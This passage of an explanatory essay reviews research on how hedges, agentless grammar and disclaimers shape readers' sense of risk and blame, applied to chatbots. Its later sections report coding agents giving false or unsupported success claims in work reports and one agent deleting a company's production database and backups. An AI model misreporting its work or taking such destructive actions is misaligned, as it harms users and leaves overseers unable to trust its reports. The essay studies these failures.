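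Other research suggests that hearers treat hedges on good news differently from hedges on bad news. In *Facework and uncertain reasoning in health communication* (2011), Pighin and Bonnefon studied 50 French students and 532 pregnant Italian women and found that people drew conclusions more confidently from uncertain bad news than from uncertain good news. A chatbot that hedges both equally could therefore leave users with a gloomier picture than intended.

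### Does worry play a part too?

The evidence for the politeness explanation is weaker for other ways of expressing risk. Clelland (2022), in *Understanding how pragmatic factors influence ambiguity in the production and comprehension of health information*, ran eight experiments with a total of 4,143 participants. Six of the experiments concern hedges and other statements of risk.

One paper looked at words such as "some", which speakers can also use to be polite. Clelland describes earlier work in which participants imagined reading a poem to an audience. When they heard that "some people loved your poem", 17% thought perhaps everyone had loved it, but when they heard that "some people hated your poem", 42% thought perhaps everyone had hated it.

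Clelland asked 673 people to imagine a doctor offering them a new drug. The doctor said that "a few", "some", "many" or "most" people who take it suffer a side effect, which was either insomnia or deafness. When the side effect was deafness, 39.5% of people heard tact, compared with 30.8% when it was insomnia. People didn't rate deafness as significantly more likely than insomnia, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .051).

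Clelland treats this as a departure from the earlier finding, but the two results may be compatible. Among Bonnefon and Villejoubert's participants, those who heard tact about deafness gave estimates about 19 percentage points higher than those who heard doubt. If tact had the same effect in Clelland's experiment, a nine-point increase in the share of people who heard it would raise the average estimate by less than two points, which is easy to miss. It is less clear why severity changed people's reading so little. Perhaps people hear "some people suffer deafness" as a fact about a drug and "you will possibly suffer from deafness" as news about themselves. Bonnefon and Villejoubert's participants also judged both conditions, which invited them to compare the two, while Clelland's judged only one.

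Another of Clelland's experiments is harder to explain by politeness. Its 697 participants imagined a trip to Sierra Leone and were given a chance of catching a disease there, such as 1 in 7. They thought the chance was higher when the disease was Ebola than when it was Lyme disease, although the numbers were the same. A ratio isn't vague in the way "possibly" is, so the worry effect seems the more natural explanation.

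Tact could still be part of the explanation if people suspect that speakers soften numbers too. Sirota and Juanchich (2012) ran four experiments on this question in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?* According to Clelland, they found that politeness affects how people interpret even an exact figure such as 50%. The best evidence against worry as the explanation is still the 295 people who heard doubt in both sentences and showed no bias. But those people may have been calmer to begin with, so both explanations are probably partly right.

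### Hedges heard as self-protection

A doctor who says "possibly" may also want to avoid blame if the prediction turns out wrong. Juanchich, Sirota and Butler (2012), in *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers and their effect on risk*, added this motive to two others, stating a probability and breaking bad news gently. On their account, a client who hears "it is possible that you will lose your investment" could take the adviser to have any of these three motives.

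Across five experiments, people most often interpreted probability words as the speaker's way of avoiding blame. This held for good and bad predictions, different probability words and different cultures. The interpretation also affected how large people thought the risk was and what they decided to do. According to Sirota and Juanchich's summary, hearers who thought the speaker was being polite or cautious about a bad outcome thought the real probability was higher than the words suggested.

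That correction assumes that self-protective speakers understate risks, but that depends on which mistake they would be blamed for. A financial adviser might fear looking foolish for predicting a crash that never comes. A doctor might be more afraid of missing a cancer, and so have a reason to say "very likely" instead of "likely".

The company behind a chatbot is probably closer to the second case. It could face a lawsuit and bad publicity if a user falls ill after the chatbot said a drug combination was fine, but hardly anyone will hear about a user who goes without a harmless painkiller. The company therefore has a reason to prefer warnings about even small risks, worded tentatively so that they commit it to little. A reader who rightly suspects self-protection should then lower their estimate of the danger. The readers in Juanchich and colleagues' experiments raised theirs, which was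 reasonable if they thought the speakers were playing the risk down.

### Do speakers hedge the way hearers suppose?

Hearers' theories about hedging could simply be wrong. To find out, researchers have to study the people who produce the hedges.

In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (2013), Juanchich and Sirota gave speakers the probability of a bad outcome to communicate and told them to be informative, tactful or cautious. Tactful and cautious speakers chose words that conveyed a lower probability. But people told to be tactful will look for some way to show it, so this doesn't establish that anyone chooses such words unprompted.

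In their 2015 study, Sirota and Juanchich left out the instructions. They asked 132 Americans to imagine that a friend had bought a used car, or had put all their savings into shares, and wanted an opinion. Participants believed there was a 50% chance that the car would break down or the shares would lose their value. They chose one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and then said what they had been trying to do. In about half the answers they were trying to state the probability, in a quarter to be tactful, and in a sixth to be cautious in case they were wrong.

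Participants' word choices varied with their motives. In the version about shares, 6% of the answers meant to inform used a phrase that was too weak for a 50% risk, compared with 26% of the tactful answers and 47% of the cautious ones. In the version about the car, the figures were 14%, 51% and 42%. Another 42% of the cautious answers about the car were too strong, which fits the idea that self-protection can lead a speaker to either understate or overstate a risk. Four participants volunteered a further motive, to exaggerate the risk so that their friend would play it safe.

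Some speakers do hedge to avoid blame, but hearers seem to overestimate how often. Sirota and Juanchich's speakers said they mainly wanted to inform, while hearers in Juanchich and colleagues' earlier experiments thought speakers mainly wanted to avoid blame. Speakers may have described their own motives too favorably. The speakers in the earlier experiments were also experts, who have more to lose from a bad prediction than a friend looking at a used car.

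Having speakers choose from a list also limits what this study can show. With only seven probability phrases available, speakers who want to be tactful have to choose a weaker one, whereas in ordinary conversation they could say "I'm sorry".

Clelland and Haigh (2023), in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, asked 200 people who were not health professionals to each play a specialist and write a letter, in their own words, about a serious diagnosis such as Alzheimer's disease. Some wrote to the patient and others to the patient's family doctor. The instructions also specified whether the specialist was certain of the diagnosis.

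Clelland's thesis, which reports the full results, found no significant difference in the number of hedges between letters to patients and letters to doctors. If people hedge out of tact, letters to patients should contain more. Uncertain writers used 5.58 hedges per letter, compared with 2.97 for writers who were certain. Letters to patients did contain more apologies and warnings of bad news, such as "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry to tell you" (1.24 per letter, compared with 0.43 in letters to doctors), and were about 20 words longer. Uncertain writers took over nine minutes on average to write to a patient and seven to write to a doctor, but writers who were certain took about as long for both. Being both tactful and honest about doubt seems to take extra work, even if it doesn't lead to more hedges.

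These results suggest that when people have other ways to be kind, their hedges mostly express doubt, but they don't rule out tactful hedging. Letters to patients contained slightly more hedges (p = .080), and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. A letter also puts the writer under less social pressure than a conversation does.

Another 200 people rated the letters. The more hedges a letter contained, the less likely they thought the patient was to have the disease, and the more polite they found the letter. So readers can hear politeness and doubt in the same hedge. Bonnefon and Villejoubert couldn't have detected this, because their participants had to choose one or the other.

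Clelland did find tact in people's choice of "some" or "many". The 474 participants played a specialist who was about 50% sure of a diagnosis, and chose how to describe the proportion of patients with the same test results who have the disease. When speaking to the patient, 76.5% chose "some" and 17.2% "many". When writing to the family doctor, 65.7% chose "some" and 26.3% "many". The overall test again just missed significance, and reached it only after Clelland left out the two rarest answers. As in Sirota and Juanchich's study, participants chose from a short list and could not add an apology.

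If human writers hedge mostly when they are unsure, readers have good reason to take a chatbot's hedges as signs of doubt too. They will be wrong whenever the hedge comes from training or company policy instead.

### What a hedge is worth when policy adds more of them

A hypothetical example shows how much such hedges can matter. A chatbot answers 1,000 questions and is unsure about 200 of them. It gets 50% of those 200 right and 95% of the other 800, which it is sure about, for 86% overall.

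Suppose first that the chatbot hedges mainly when it is in doubt, on 90% of its unsure answers and 5% of its sure ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a hedged answer is right. The top line counts hedged answers that are right, as a share of all answers, and the bottom line counts all hedged answers:

P(right | hedge) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.128 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 58%

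Now suppose that a cautious policy makes the chatbot hedge on 70% of its sure answers too. It knows exactly as much as before, but the same calculation gives a different result:

P(right | hedge) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.622 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 84%

| | Hedges mainly from doubt | Hedges from policy too |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 220 | 740 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is right | 58% | 84% |
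| Chance that a plain answer is right | 94% | 92% |
| Chance that the chatbot is unsure, given a hedge | 82% | 24% |

With the first chatbot, a hedge is a good reason to check the answer. With the second, a hedged answer is almost as likely to be right as the average answer, so the hedge is almost no guide to accuracy. The calculation assumes that, among answers the chatbot is equally sure of, hedged ones are right as often as unhedged ones. How closely real chatbots resemble either of these two depends on whether they hedge mainly when they are unsure.

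Readers who take the second chatbot's hedges for doubt will treat its hedged answers as 58% likely to be right, when 84% of them are. They will spend time checking good answers or ignore good advice. Of the 740 hedges, 560 are on answers the chatbot was sure about.

Readers who skip over the hedges make the opposite mistake. They assume every answer has the average 86% chance of being right, which is close to the truth for hedged answers as a group. But the chatbot really doubted 180 of the hedged answers, and half of those are wrong, so these readers will accept 90 wrong answers that came with a truthful warning. If they then switch to the first chatbot, they will overestimate the accuracy of its hedged answers by 28 percentage points.

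Even a skilled reader can't tell doubt from policy in the second chatbot's hedges, because it uses the same words for both. Even someone who knew every figure in the example could do no better than 84% for each hedged answer. The developer could help by wording the two kinds of hedge differently. The chatbot might say "I'm not sure this is right" only when it is in doubt, and put routine advice to see a pharmacist in a separate sentence.

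Bonnefon and Villejoubert described both mistakes among people in their 2005 paper. A patient who takes real doubt for tact will overestimate the chance of being ill. The opposite mistake can happen when an employee who is certain the boss is wrong says "you may be mistaken" to avoid being rude, and the boss hears doubt and doesn't reconsider. Bosses who only ever hear polite corrections could become overconfident, since every objection seems tentative. They suggest that intelligence agencies may be the worst case, because their staff work in hierarchies and constantly use words like "possibly" about severe events.

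A chatbot that always corrects its users gently could have a similar effect. If a user is wrong about a drug interaction and reads "it may be worth double-checking that", they might reasonably take it to mean that there is no strong objection.

### A model of speakers who want to be kind

The basic version of the Rational Speech Act framework, which models how listeners reason about a speaker's choice of words, assumes that speakers only want to inform. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, added the wish to be kind. In the core of their model, a speaker who knows that the state of the world is *s* gives each possible utterance *w* a score:

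U(w; s) = φ × ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) × E[V | w] − cost(w)

P(s | w) is how strongly a literal-minded listener would believe the truth after hearing *w*, so the first term rewards being informative. V is how good or bad a state is for the listener to believe in, and E[V | w] is the average of V over that listener's beliefs after hearing *w*, so the second term rewards kindness. The weight φ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about kindness, to 1, for one who cares only about information. The last term is the effort of saying *w*. Speakers usually choose the utterance with the highest score.

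Some invented numbers show how this could produce a severity bias. A doctor either expects a patient to develop a condition or doubts it, and can say "probably" or "possibly". A literal-minded patient who hears "probably" would be 90% confident that the doctor expects the condition, and one who hears "possibly" would be 30% confident. The doctor gives information and kindness equal weight (φ = 0.5), and both words take the same effort. Believing that the doctor expects the condition has a value of −1 for insomnia and −5 for deafness, and believing that the doctor doubts it has a value of 0. For a doctor who expects deafness, "probably" scores 0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × (−5 × 0.9), or about −2.30. The doctor chooses each word with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score.

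| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "probably" for a doctor who expects it | −0.50 | −2.30 |
| Score of "possibly" for a doctor who expects it | −0.75 | −1.35 |
| Chance that a doctor who expects it says "possibly" | 44% | 72% |
| Chance that a doctor who doubts it says "possibly" | 78% | 92% |
| Patient's confidence that the doctor expects it, after "possibly" | 36% | 44% |

A doctor who expects insomnia will usually say so, but one who expects deafness will usually soften the news. A patient who understands this, and who initially thought each condition was 50% likely, will find "possibly" less reassuring about deafness than about insomnia. The patient can show this bias without being worried or irrational.

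In this example, tact can make "possibly" uninformative, but it can't raise the patient's confidence above the original 50%. That would require the doctor to have a third option, such as not mentioning deafness at all. If doctors mention deafness only when they have some reason to, even a gently worded mention is bad news. People who are used to doctors could reason the same way about a chatbot ("why bring it up if it isn't likely?"), but they would be mistaken if the chatbot mentions every risk it can, however unlikely.

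Yoon and colleagues' full model adds two steps. Listeners infer both the facts and how much weight the speaker gives each goal, so they can conclude that the news is bad and that the speaker was being kind. Speakers anticipate this and choose words that will make them look kind and informative. The researchers tested the model on reactions to performances such as a poem reading. When a performance was bad and the speaker wanted to be both kind and informative, people favoured indirect remarks such as "it wasn't terrible". The full model predicted people's choices accurately, and did better than versions with only some of the goals.

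The model has no term for avoiding blame, the motive that participants in Juanchich and colleagues' study suspected most often. Researchers could easily add a term for expected blame, but its effect would depend on whether speakers were blamed more for false alarms or for missed dangers. Researchers can also fit the model's weights to a language model's word choices.

### Would people hear tact in a chatbot's hedge?

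Bonnefon and Villejoubert, Juanchich and colleagues, and Clelland all asked participants about human speakers, usually doctors or advisers. They did not test whether people hear tact when the speaker is an AI, so their findings apply to chatbots only by analogy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, though, a few participants suspected that the AI system was hedging to avoid liability.

Readers may hear a chatbot's hedges differently from a person's. To hear tact, a reader has to think that the speaker cares about their feelings, or at least has learned to act that way. Some users will readily believe this of a chatbot that apologizes and sympathizes, while others will find the idea absurd. Self-protection may carry over more easily, since users know that a company with lawyers makes the product. If so, people may hear less tact and more blame avoidance in a chatbot's hedge than in a doctor's.

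An experiment could settle much of this by showing people the deafness and insomnia sentences and attributing them to either a doctor or a chatbot. It should include a plain version of each sentence, which Bonnefon and Villejoubert left out, to show whether the hedge raises or lowers perceived risk overall. Participants should also rate doubt, tact and self-protection on separate scales, since one "possibly" can suggest all three. To avoid suggesting tact to participants, the researchers could ask half of them about probability first and the other half about motives first.

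## Does leaving out who acted reduce blame?

Impersonal wording can leave out who is responsible without weakening the claim, as a hedge would. "The file was deleted" is as definite as "I deleted the file", but it omits who deleted it.

Experiments suggest that people assign somewhat less blame when a description leaves out who acted. The size of the effect depends on the kind of sentence, and a passive that still names the actor after "by" has little or no effect. Most of the evidence comes from stories about people. One experiment concerns an AI system that causes harm, and there seem to be none on how an AI model words a report of its own mistake.

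### Four forms that people call passive

People often use "passive voice" to mean any sentence that seems to avoid assigning responsibility. The journalist Radley Balko coined the term "exonerative tense" for the way police statements and news stories describe killings by officers. Several constructions can have this effect, and *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025), a study of American television news, distinguishes four of them from the active voice. The examples about a file are invented.

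| Form | Police example | File example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | A police officer killed a man | I deleted the file | Nothing |
| Full passive | A man was killed by a police officer | The file was deleted by me | Nothing, but the actor comes last |
| Agentless passive | A man was killed | The file was deleted | Who acted |
| Intransitive | A man died | The file disappeared | Who acted, and whether anybody did |
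| Abstract noun | An officer-involved shooting | A file deletion event | Who did what to whom |

The agentless passive is easy to confuse with the intransitive, but only the passive implies that somebody acted. An intransitive describes an event that may have happened by itself. Adding a purpose shows the difference. "The file was deleted to save space" makes sense because the reader imagines an unnamed person who wanted the space. "The file disappeared to save space" doesn't, because nothing in the sentence implies such a person.

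Abstract nouns can be vaguer still. "An officer-involved shooting" mentions an officer, but not that the officer fired or that anyone died.

The same forms can hide who should act next. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) examines research on generative AI in universities. A rough automatic count found 800 passives, 780 of which named no actor, and 1,152 abstract nouns related to responsibility. A sentence such as "Verification is essential" sounds responsible but doesn't specify who should do the checking. In the cautious ibuprofen answer, "a healthcare professional should be consulted" has a similar gap, although most users will guess that they should do the consulting.

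### Mrs Smith and the candle

In 2008 a California judge refused to change a ballot measure's title, which began with the word "Eliminates", ruling that there was "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) tested that claim in *How much for a transitive?*.

The participants, 236 Stanford students, read a story about a Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In one version, "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". Both versions said that she stood up, reached for the burning napkin and jumped back, and they used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. The quoted wording is transitive in the first version and intransitive in the second, but both are in the active voice.

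Students who read the intransitive version blamed Mrs Smith less than those who read the transitive version (an average of 4.01 against 4.83 on a 7-point scale). They also thought she should pay less of the $1,500 damage ($689 against $935). The difference in blame is about half a standard deviation. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen reader of the transitive version would blame her more than a randomly chosen reader of the intransitive version about 65% of the time.

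In a second study, 179 students also read that an independent panel had scored Mrs Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Those who read the transitive version still charged her $153 more. By comparison, raising the panel's score from 1 to 4 added $189. So the wording affected how much students charged her even when someone else had already judged her blame.

One objection is that the two stories don't describe the same event. A reader of "the candle toppled" may picture an unsteady candle and reasonably blame Mrs Smith less. Fausey and Boroditsky's third study partly addresses this objection. It used the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which Justin Timberlake's last dance move exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. The 589 participants read either that "he unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some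 also watched a video of it, before or after reading.

Participants put 39% of the blame on Timberlake after the transitive version and 30% after the intransitive one. They attributed 34% of the outcome to chance after the transitive version and 43% after the intransitive one. The effect of the wording did not differ significantly between people who had watched the video and people who hadn't.

Missing facts about what happened can't fully explain that result. But a video of a movement doesn't show whether it was intentional, which is what people argued about. Readers may have taken "he tore" to mean that the writer thought he did it on purpose, and "it tore" to mean that the writer thought he didn't. That would be the kind of inference Grice described, from the writer's choice of words to what the writer thinks.

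Court records show a similar pattern. In killings tried at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913, 65% of trials ended in a guilty verdict when the record said "killed", compared with 56% when it said "died". This is weaker evidence, because witnesses may have said "killed" more often when the defendant was obviously guilty.

### Does it work in other languages?

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant studies with the original texts. The results held up with a large sample of English speakers in the United States. With Croatian students reading in Croatian, the transitive version raised blame by a smaller amount and did not affect the fine in either experiment. FORRT's *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*,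 an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the work.

In a later Croatian student thesis, *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, Posavec tested more stories and found an effect on blame in only some of them and no effect on penalties in any.

It isn't clear why Croatian should differ, but the wording may be less informative there. If speakers routinely say that a candle toppled when somebody knocked it over, readers have little reason to draw conclusions from the wording, just as readers of Japanese seem to conclude less from a hedge. But the samples differed as well as the languages, since the American participants weren't all students. For now, the finding is solid for English and uncertain elsewhere, which matters for chatbots that answer in dozens of languages.

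### What "officer-involved" does

Moreno-Medina and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, and theirs did include passives. In March 2022, 2,402 American adults read a short news story about a real police killing, without the names. The opening sentence came in one of four versions:

- A police officer killed a 52-year-old man.
- A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer.
- A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting.
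- A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting.

Half of the participants also read that the man "was reportedly armed".

Together, the two "officer-involved" versions cut the share of people who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13%. They also reduced support for a penalty from the police department by 7% and for a legal penalty by 8%. The full passive made no significant difference to any of these measures.

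The two grammatical choices lowered the share who held the officer responsible by 9 points. Saying that the man was reportedly armed, which most people would think highly relevant, had the same effect. For penalties, the weapon mattered a good deal more than the wording, reducing support by about a fifth.

The experiment doesn't show which grammatical choice lowered blame. Both versions that lowered it contain the abstract noun "officer-involved shooting", so the researchers didn't test the agentless passive or the intransitive alone. They had a good reason, because "A man was killed" doesn't reveal that the police were there, and a reader who doesn't know that can hardly judge the officer. But the 9-point difference therefore reflects a mixture of forms, and it could understate the effect of not mentioning the actor anywhere in a text.

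News programmes use such wording more often for killings by police than for killings by civilians. In Moreno-Medina and colleagues' sample of about 193,000 television stories, 35.6% of the stories about police killings used at least one of the four forms, compared with 28.8% of stories about civilian killings with a known suspect. The gap was wider in opening sentences. It was also about twice as wide when the victim was not reported to have a weapon, which is when viewers would be most inclined to blame the officer. Station ownership and local politics didn't seem to explain the pattern. Police departments' statements may explain it, since vaguer statements tended to go with vaguer coverage of the same incident.

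### Readers pass the wording on

At the end of the experiment, participants retold the story in their own words. Two assistants who didn't know which version each person had read then coded 1,198 of the retellings. The table gives approximate percentages, calculated by adding the estimated differences to the figures for the active version.

| Version read | Said that police shot or killed the man | Used the active voice | Named no actor |
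|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| Full passive | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Agentless passive and noun | 90% | 46% | 19% |
| Intransitive and noun | 76% | 38% | 29% |

After reading that a man "was killed in an officer-involved shooting", nearly everyone still reported that the police had killed or shot him. So if the agentless passive lowers blame, it probably isn't because readers fail to work out who did it. Moreno-Medina and colleagues suggest that a more active sentence may create a more vivid picture or stronger emotional response.

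After "died", the share who said so was 16 points lower. The researchers think the intransitive may change the information people take away. That is plausible, but the other two columns are a reason for some caution. People tended to copy the grammar they had read, so some who wrote that the man "died in an officer-involved shooting" may have known who fired and just reused the phrase.

The copying could matter in its own right, because a reader who knows who acted can still pass on a sentence that omits the actor, and the next reader will have only that sentence.

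### Denials and apologies

A company accused of wrongdoing describes its own conduct, as a chatbot does when it has made a mistake, whereas news programmes describe what other people did. Fannes and Claeys (2023) ran two experiments on statements by accused companies, comparing denials with apologies and the active voice with the passive. People held the company more responsible after an apology than after a denial.

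Leaving out who acted might help a company more in a denial than in an apology. A hypothetical dairy accused of selling contaminated milk could say "we did not sell contaminated milk" or "no contaminated milk was sold". The second wording leaves the company out while readers are still deciding what to believe. If the dairy says "we are sorry that contaminated milk was sold", readers know whose milk it was and why the dairy is apologizing, so they fill in the missing "by us".

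Leaving out the actor can reduce blame even when readers know who acted. Everyone in the Super Bowl study knew about Timberlake, but they didn't know whether the incident was his fault or an accident, and an apology largely settles that question. Perhaps grammar affects blame mainly while fault is still in dispute. The police experiment supports this idea only weakly. The estimated effects were larger when the story didn't mention a weapon, which left readers with less reason to excuse the officer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

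### Blaming an AI and blaming its maker

When an AI system causes harm, people can blame the system or the company that made it. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested whether grammar shifts blame from one to the other. The 122 American students in the final sample read about a chatbot called "Dr. A.I." whose home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one.

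In the version that presented the AI as an actor, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the version that presented it as a tool, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Participants then rated how responsible each party was from 1 to 100. The passive wording still names the AI, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a sentence leaves the AI out.

| Average responsibility | AI as actor | AI as tool |
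|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average ratings hardly differ, but Petersen and Almor warn that averages are a poor summary because the ratings were so unevenly distributed. Ratings for the AI clustered at 0, 50 and 100, as if some people thought a program can't be responsible for anything and others thought it was clearly responsible.

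In a regression model suited to such data, the effect of the wording depended on experience with AI (p = .032). People who said they had little experience held the AI more responsible when the text presented it as an actor, while those with more experience if anything held it less responsible. Petersen and Almor explain this by anthropomorphism. Someone without a clear idea of how a chatbot works may treat it like a person when the grammar suggests one.

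They also conclude that the actor version lowered the responsibility people assigned to the company, whatever their experience. The evidence for this is weaker than the claim suggests. On raw averages, people assigned the company slightly more responsibility in the actor version. The reported effect comes from a model in which wording and experience interact, and in such a model the figure for wording alone usually describes people at one particular level of experience, not everyone.

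The two texts also differ in more than grammar. Only the actor version contains the word "error", which is itself a judgment. The tool version makes the company more prominent by opening with it and referring to "the company's data". Most participants had very little experience, with a median self-rating of 10 out of 100, so the "more experienced" ones weren't necessarily experts. The study is a reason to investigate further, but it can't support a confident claim that saying "the AI made an error" protects the company.

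### "I deleted the file" or "the file was deleted"

Suppose a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf, deletes a file it should have kept. It could report this by writing "I deleted the file", "the file was deleted" or "the file is no longer present". No published experiment seems to have compared such reports while keeping everything else the same, so any prediction has to be made by analogy.

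The restaurant and police studies suggest that users would blame the agent less after the impersonal versions. If grammar matters mainly while fault is in dispute, this difference in blame would shrink once the agent admitted the mistake. Users also might not notice the wording. Computers have displayed messages like "file deleted" for decades, and few people take them as an attempt to avoid blame.

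For a user who wasn't watching, though, the main problem may be not knowing who acted, rather than how much to blame them. If a newspaper says that a man was killed in an officer-involved shooting, most readers can work out who did it. But a user who reads "the file was deleted" may have no way to tell whether it was deleted by the agent, a colleague, a backup script, or another agent on the same project. If the agent did it, the user should check what else it removed and perhaps restrict its access, but restricting the agent won't help if a script did it.

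A coding agent's report is often the only account a user has of what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely follow each step of the agent's work and that later agents rely on earlier reports to continue it. If agents and developers copy the grammar of the reports they read, as the readers of the police story did, an actor left out of the first report could stay missing from all the later ones.

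Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports with the record of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They did not study grammatical voice, but several of the false claims in their examples have no actor, such as "Done", "All clean" and "All changes are in place". These phrases leave out who checked the work and how, rather than who was at fault, so it is easy to miss that nobody checked it.

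The most common fault was a false claim of success, not evasive wording about a failure. In a separate set of 339 problematic claims, which users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken, or when, though the set excludes misreported actions that users never noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent giving a false account of what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise, and an active sentence such as "I updated all 15 files" would have been just as false.

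### Saying "I" without admitting anything

Models can also be very direct about their mistakes. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company called PocketOS. Live Science's headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, quotes the model's later account, in which "I" is the subject of an active verb. But according to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, the model confessed after the company's founder, Jer Crane, confronted it. This single case shows how a model can write once a user has accused it, but it can't show how models usually report an error that nobody has noticed yet.

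Ordinary chatbot apologies are often in the first person too, but they don't necessarily admit fault. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) quotes a typical one, "I apologize if my previous response was unclear". The subject is "I" and the verb is active, but "if" leaves open whether anything was wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. It found an explicit apology in 33% of replies. Of those, 59% kept the original claim, compared with 68% of the replies without an apology, so models that apologized were only slightly more likely to have changed their answer.

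A speaker can also accept blame without naming who acted. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of which chatbot apologies people prefer, describes earlier research in which robots kept users' trust better by accepting responsibility than by blaming something else. The example of accepting responsibility is "There was a failure in my speech module". That sentence uses the abstract noun "failure" and names no actor, but the listener still learns that the fault was the robot's.

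So the grammar of a report and its admission of fault can vary separately, as these invented reports show.

| | Admits fault | Doesn't admit fault |
|---|---|---|
| First person | I deleted the file by mistake. | I apologize if the file's status was unclear. |
| Impersonal | The file was deleted because of an error in my command. | The file was deleted. |

"I deleted the file by mistake" says who acted and admits a mistake, while "the file was deleted" does neither, so comparing only these two sentences wouldn't show which difference affected the user. Most of the research on AI errors is about admitting mistakes, not grammar. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), an experiment with voice assistants that had made a mistake and then recovered from it, found that people preferred a serious apology that accepted the blame. They were more willing to use the assistant again after no apology than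 after one that didn't accept blame. This suggests that an evasive report could do an AI model more harm than good, at least when the user already knows what happened.

Admitting an error may also do only limited damage to trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment on trust in chatbots, participants revised a false belief equally well whether a social chatbot corrected its own error or the correction came from elsewhere, but the chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. Participants took self-correction as a sign of honesty, although some didn't regain all the trust they had before the error.

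These results favour "I deleted the file by mistake" over "the file was deleted", but the first-person version isn't neutral either. It blames the model, when the user may have given it unnecessary access or its developer may have failed to make it ask before deleting anything. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* distinguished between who or what could be blamed within an AI system, including the code and the programmers, but "I" doesn't make those distinctions. A more useful report would give both the action and its cause: "I ran a cleanup command that deleted the file. I hadn't checked what the command would match, and nothing required me to ask you first."

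## Do disclaimers change beliefs or behaviour?

A disclaimer is a separate statement that limits what the speaker takes responsibility for. Unlike a hedge, it doesn't change the wording of the claims, so readers have to decide which claims to doubt, if any. In the few experiments on AI answers, disclaimers sometimes changed what people planned to do but hardly changed how much they trusted the source.

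### Three kinds of disclaimer

| What it is about | Example | What a reader could learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | "I am an AI, not a doctor" | Nobody qualified has checked the answer | Whether the answer is right |
| Reliability | "Check this answer" | The system makes mistakes | How often, and whether this is one |
| Responsibility | "This is not legal advice" | The company doesn't want to answer for the result | Whether the advice is sound |

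Most users already know that a chatbot isn't a doctor. Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, cooperative speakers don't tell people what they already know, so a reader may look for another reason for the disclaimer, such as that the question is unusually risky or that the company's lawyers wanted it there. "This is not legal advice" is even stranger after a paragraph of what looks like legal advice. Some readers will treat it as a formality, and others will think the chatbot has withdrawn its recommendation.

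"Ask your pharmacist" differs from a disclaimer because it recommends an action without limiting the speaker's responsibility. Researchers who count disclaimers usually keep such referrals separate, although users may not distinguish between the two.

### Denying a fault and admitting a weakness

Between people, a disclaimer can draw attention to what it denies. In *I Don't Mean to Sound Arrogant, but…*, El-Alayli, Myers and colleagues (2008) ran four studies and found that speakers who deny being arrogant, lazy or selfish can seem more so. Of five possible explanations, the best supported was that the disclaimer makes listeners expect arrogance, so they are more likely to hear it in what follows.

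Other work suggests, by contrast, that disclaimers can help a speaker. In *The Credibility Dilemma*, Wald, Chaudhry and Risen (2023) gave people a poor first impression of a speaker, who then boasted. People found the boast more believable when it followed an admission such as "I'm not that good at writing, but…", which made the speaker seem self-aware and sincere. In an interview with Chicago Booth, a business school, Ann McGill says phrases like "don't get me wrong" can also show that a critic isn't a crank, but she warns that some of them have become "a license to kill".

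These results are consistent if denying a fault works differently from admitting a weakness. "I am an AI, not a doctor" admits a weakness, so it may make a chatbot seem more honest and its advice more credible, even though it is meant as a warning. "I don't want to alarm you, but" is a denial, and could make the user expect alarming news. Both predictions are based on an analogy with human speakers.

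### Three tests on AI answers

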